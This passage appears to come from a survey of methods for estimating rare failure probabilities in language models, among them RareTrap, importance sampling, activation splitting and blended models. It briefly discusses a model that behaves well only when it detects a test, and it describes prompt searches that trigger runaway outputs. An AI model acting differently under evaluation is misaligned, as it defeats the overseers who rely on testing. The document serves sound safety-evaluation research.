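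An evaluator could start with 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 with the highest scores, using the lowest of those scores as a threshold. Each of the 100 prompts then starts a chain. At each step, the evaluator makes a small random change to the prompt and accepts the new version if its score is still above the threshold. Otherwise, the old version stays. The rule for proposing changes must preserve the original relative frequencies of prompts above the threshold. After 900 steps across all the chains, the evaluator has 1,000 prompts above the threshold and can keep the top 100 again.

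The five stages take 4,600 runs of the model. If all draws within a stage were independent, the estimate would have a relative error of about 21%. Plain sampling would need 2.2 million outputs to match that. But neighbouring prompts in a chain are similar, and they are identical whenever the evaluator rejects a change. If prompts in the same chain of ten have a correlation of 0.3, the earlier formula for clustered draws gives a design effect of 3.7 in each stage after the first, and the relative error rises to about 38%. The true error can be larger, because separate chains may descend from the same early prompt.

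Splitting also depends on being able to get from mild cases to extreme ones through small changes. If a rare prompt causes a severe failure but all similar prompts get ordinary answers, small changes to other prompts are unlikely to lead to it. The estimate will then usually be too low, as it is when an altered model almost never produces one kind of failure.

Evaluators can also split a single prompt's answers while the model is still writing them. In the method of Liu and colleagues, the model writes many answers in parallel and pauses at set points. At each pause, the evaluator copies the partial answers that look likely to turn harmful, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights. Suppose 100 partial answers each have a weight of 0.01, and ten look likely to turn harmful. If the evaluator expands those ten to 50 and cuts the other 90 to 50, the weights become 0.002 and 0.018. Each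 copy that does turn harmful then adds only 0.002 to the estimated probability.

Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased however the evaluator groups the partial answers, although a poor grouping makes it less precise. They group the partial answers by the model's internal representations, so the method as tested needs access to those. All text comes from the original model, so an evaluator who changes the definition of a failure can reuse the same outputs. An altered model built for the old definition might almost never produce failures of the new kind.

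### Runaway answers from random prompts

RareTrap, a method by Eshra and colleagues, uses splitting to find prompts that make a model write 20,000 tokens or more, or repeat itself almost endlessly. The evaluator only has to send prompts and read the responses, so the method also works on commercial models. Each prompt is a string of 40 tokens determined by 200 random numbers, and the chains make small changes to those numbers.

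For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the threshold rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. About 33.5% of the responses in the last stage reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This estimate took 3,700 responses. Plain sampling with the same number would have found about one runaway answer. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%, and nearly all of the runaway responses used the whole token limit on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text.

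Ten open-weight models differed even more. With prompts built from Qwen3-0.6B's vocabulary, the estimated chance of a 20,000-token answer ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. The source of the vocabulary also had a large effect.

| Model tested | Runaway answers, prompts from its own vocabulary | Runaway answers, prompts from Qwen3-0.6B's vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
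| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The prompts are random strings that few users would send, so Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as deployment rates. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also suggests that they were unlike ordinary requests.

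To check RareTrap, Eshra and colleagues ran it five times in each of four settings. In each setting, the average estimate fell within the 95% interval from plain sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities covered by those comparisons. Tied scores, which occur when several prompts produce answers of the same length, can bias the result because each stage assumes that exactly a tenth of the prompts pass the threshold.

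### A test problem with known answers

To compare estimation methods, researchers need rare events whose probabilities they can measure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced a test problem that later work has reused. A small language model reads a random string of tokens and always outputs its most probable next token. The task is to estimate how often that output is one particular token.

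They used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as fragments of Python code or Spanish text. For each combination, they chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They had measured these probabilities with about 4.3 billion random inputs, but each estimation method could run the model only about 65,500 times. With that many runs, plain sampling would find even the most common targets less than once on average.

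Wu and Hilton tried two forms of importance sampling. The first raises the frequency of tokens that push the model towards the target, treating each position in the input separately. The second changes one token at a time in a chain, so it can also find combinations of tokens that work together. The first did better on the smaller models, and the second did better on the larger ones.

They compared the two forms of importance sampling with extrapolation from activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes to produce its output. The better of their two extrapolation methods splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats the parts as independent. An evaluator can then combine every observed value of one part with every observed value of the other. 65,500 inputs give about 4.3 billion combinations, some of which may produce the target even if none of the inputs did. Both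 forms of importance sampling were more accurate than this method, which was more accurate than plain sampling.

Wu and Hilton still saw a reason to develop extrapolation, because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, and sometimes that is not feasible. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that cannot practically be reversed to recover the input. No search would find an input that produces a given code, but treating the codes as random immediately gives the probability of that code.

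This matters for a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test. Wu and Hilton suggest defining a distribution broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to every input the model could receive in deployment, then estimating how often the model would fail catastrophically on inputs drawn from it. The ratio B of an input's frequency in deployment to its frequency in evaluation would then be finite but possibly enormous, so the evaluator would have to show that the failure probability is extremely small.

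Parulekar and Liu combined the two ideas in July 2026 by applying splitting to activations instead of text. They fit a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations from ordinary inputs, then run chains through it towards activations that give the target token a larger margin over its strongest competitor. The method doesn't need to find a triggering text, and it doesn't treat two parts of an observed activation as interchangeable.

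On the same test problem, importance sampling often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and returned zero. Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method avoided zeros but overestimated, especially for the rarest tokens. The new method was less biased overall, but its errors varied more from token to token. Which of the two ranked higher depended on the scoring rule. Wu and Hilton had removed the zeros by adjusting every method's results with a formula fitted to the known probabilities, but an evaluator couldn't do this when the true probability is unknown.

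Activation splitting can give wrong estimates because the fitted distribution may have the wrong tail, and the chains may reach activations that no text can produce. The reference probabilities are also uncertain. An output with a probability of 1 in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a relative error of about 48%. No one has shown that the results hold for larger models or for behaviour that takes more than one token. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer worried about a single token could filter it out.

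### Rare properties of whole texts

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, estimate probabilities for complete texts written in response to a fixed prompt. Their test model, TinyStories-8M, writes simple children's stories, and one of their questions is how often it writes something very hard to read. If φ(x) is the readability score of text x, with higher values for harder texts, they sample from the tilted distribution

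p_λ(x) = p(x) × e^(−λφ(x)) / Z(λ)

where Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. A negative λ favours hard texts. At λ = −1, a ten-point higher score multiplies a text's relative probability by about 22,000.

The model can't sample from this distribution directly, so Dorman and colleagues build a chain of texts. At each step, they cut the current text at some point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result by a rule that makes texts appear in the tilted proportions in the long run. They run chains at several values of λ and pool the texts to estimate the unknown constants Z(λ). They then reweight the texts to estimate probabilities under the original model.

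According to the lay summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, eight million generated texts were enough to study properties with an estimated frequency of one in a hundred trillion. Plain sampling would need about 10^16 texts for a relative error of 10%, so it can't confirm an estimate that small. Tilting doesn't rule out any text the model could produce, but a chain of limited length may still miss some kinds of hard text. Generating eight million texts is affordable with a tiny model but would be expensive with a large commercial one, and Dorman and colleagues expect that applying the approach to such models will require substantial further work.

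### The claim of 30 times fewer outputs

In a forum post, Pernice and Aranguri propose estimating a model's rate of harmful answers by extrapolating from a less safe version of it. They mix the two models' next-token scores in varying proportions, from α = 0 for the less safe version to α = 1 for the original. When the rate of harmful answers was below about 50%, its logarithm fell roughly linearly as α rose. They fit a line to the mixtures that still produce harmful answers and extend it to the original model.

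For example, if 10% of answers are harmful at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7, the line reaches 1 in 100,000 at α = 1. If the rate at α = 0.7 were 2% instead, the forecast would be 16 times as high. With 100 outputs per blend, those two rates differ by one harmful answer on average. Using more blends reduces this sensitivity.

The new method's headline result, matching plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer outputs, comes from a test of how well each method separated two groups of requests. Pernice and Aranguri took 200 harmful requests and kept those that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times out of 100. They divided these into requests that drew at least one harmful answer in 100,000 outputs and requests that drew none. They scored each method by the probability that it gave a random request from the first group a higher estimate than a random request from the second.

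This measure depends only on the order of the estimates, so the result would be the same if every estimate were 1,000 times too low. The test therefore supports using the method to find requests worth sampling more, but doesn't establish that its probability estimates are accurate.

Pernice and Aranguri's comparison with importance sampling also has a weakness. They drew directly from the less safe model, whereas Angell and colleagues first tuned their altered model to reduce the error, so the result doesn't show that the new method would beat tuned importance sampling. The comparison with plain sampling was biased against the new method. Pernice and Aranguri simulated plain sampling from the same 100,000 outputs that defined the two groups, so it could never produce a harmful answer for a request in the group without any.

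The evidence covers one model with 4 billion parameters, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that the straight line may not hold elsewhere. They suggest applying the method to whole tests, including conversations with several turns, but report no results for such tests.

### Access, assumptions and cost

The table compares these methods with the Gumbel-tail method.

| Method | Access needed | What must hold for a good estimate | Scale of the published tests |
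|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights | The altered model often produces every important kind of failure | 500 to 1,000 outputs per prompt |
| RareTrap (Eshra and colleagues) | Prompts and responses | Small changes lead from mild cases to extreme ones | 200 to 3,700 responses per estimate |
| Activation splitting (Parulekar and Liu) | Internal activations | The fitted distribution has the right tail | Many calculations on stored activations |
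| Tilted chains (Dorman and colleagues) | New endings to partial texts | The chains reach every important kind of text | 8 million texts |
| Blended models (Pernice and Aranguri) | Next-token scores of the model and a less safe version | The logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line | 10 to 100 outputs per blend and prompt |
| Gumbel-tail (Jones and colleagues) | Token probabilities, or repeated outputs | The highest risk scores have a straight tail | 100 to 1,000 prompts |

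Only the Gumbel-tail method forecasts the worst case among a larger number of new prompts. The others estimate a probability for a particular prompt or for a stated distribution of prompts. Angell and colleagues suggest feeding importance-sampling estimates into the Gumbel-tail method. At 500 outputs per prompt, an evaluator would have to generate and judge 500,000 outputs for the 1,000 prompts in the running example. Calculating the probability of one fixed harmful sentence would take only 1,000 passes through the model, but it would use a much narrower definition of harm.

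Errors in the targeted estimates would carry over into the forecast, which depends heavily on the few highest scores. An altered model that rarely produced the most likely kind of failure could make one of those estimates ten times too low.

A practical objection to aimed sampling is that it deliberately produces failures. An evaluator estimating the probability that a model gives dangerous instructions may end up with hundreds of sets of such instructions, along with an altered model that gives them readily. Both need protection from theft and misuse. Pernice and Aranguri point out that developers usually already have less safe versions of their models, so the added risk for them may be small. An outside evaluator would have to create or obtain such a version. RareTrap needs no altered model, but it produces a collection of prompts that cause the failure. Eshra and colleagues suggest using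 these prompts to retrain and retest the model, but an attacker could use them to run up a provider's costs.

The objection is weaker for methods that work with the model's internal numbers. Activation extrapolation and the fixed-sentence calculation can give a probability without the model writing anything harmful, though the first relies on an assumed distribution and the second requires the evaluator to choose the harmful sentence in advance.
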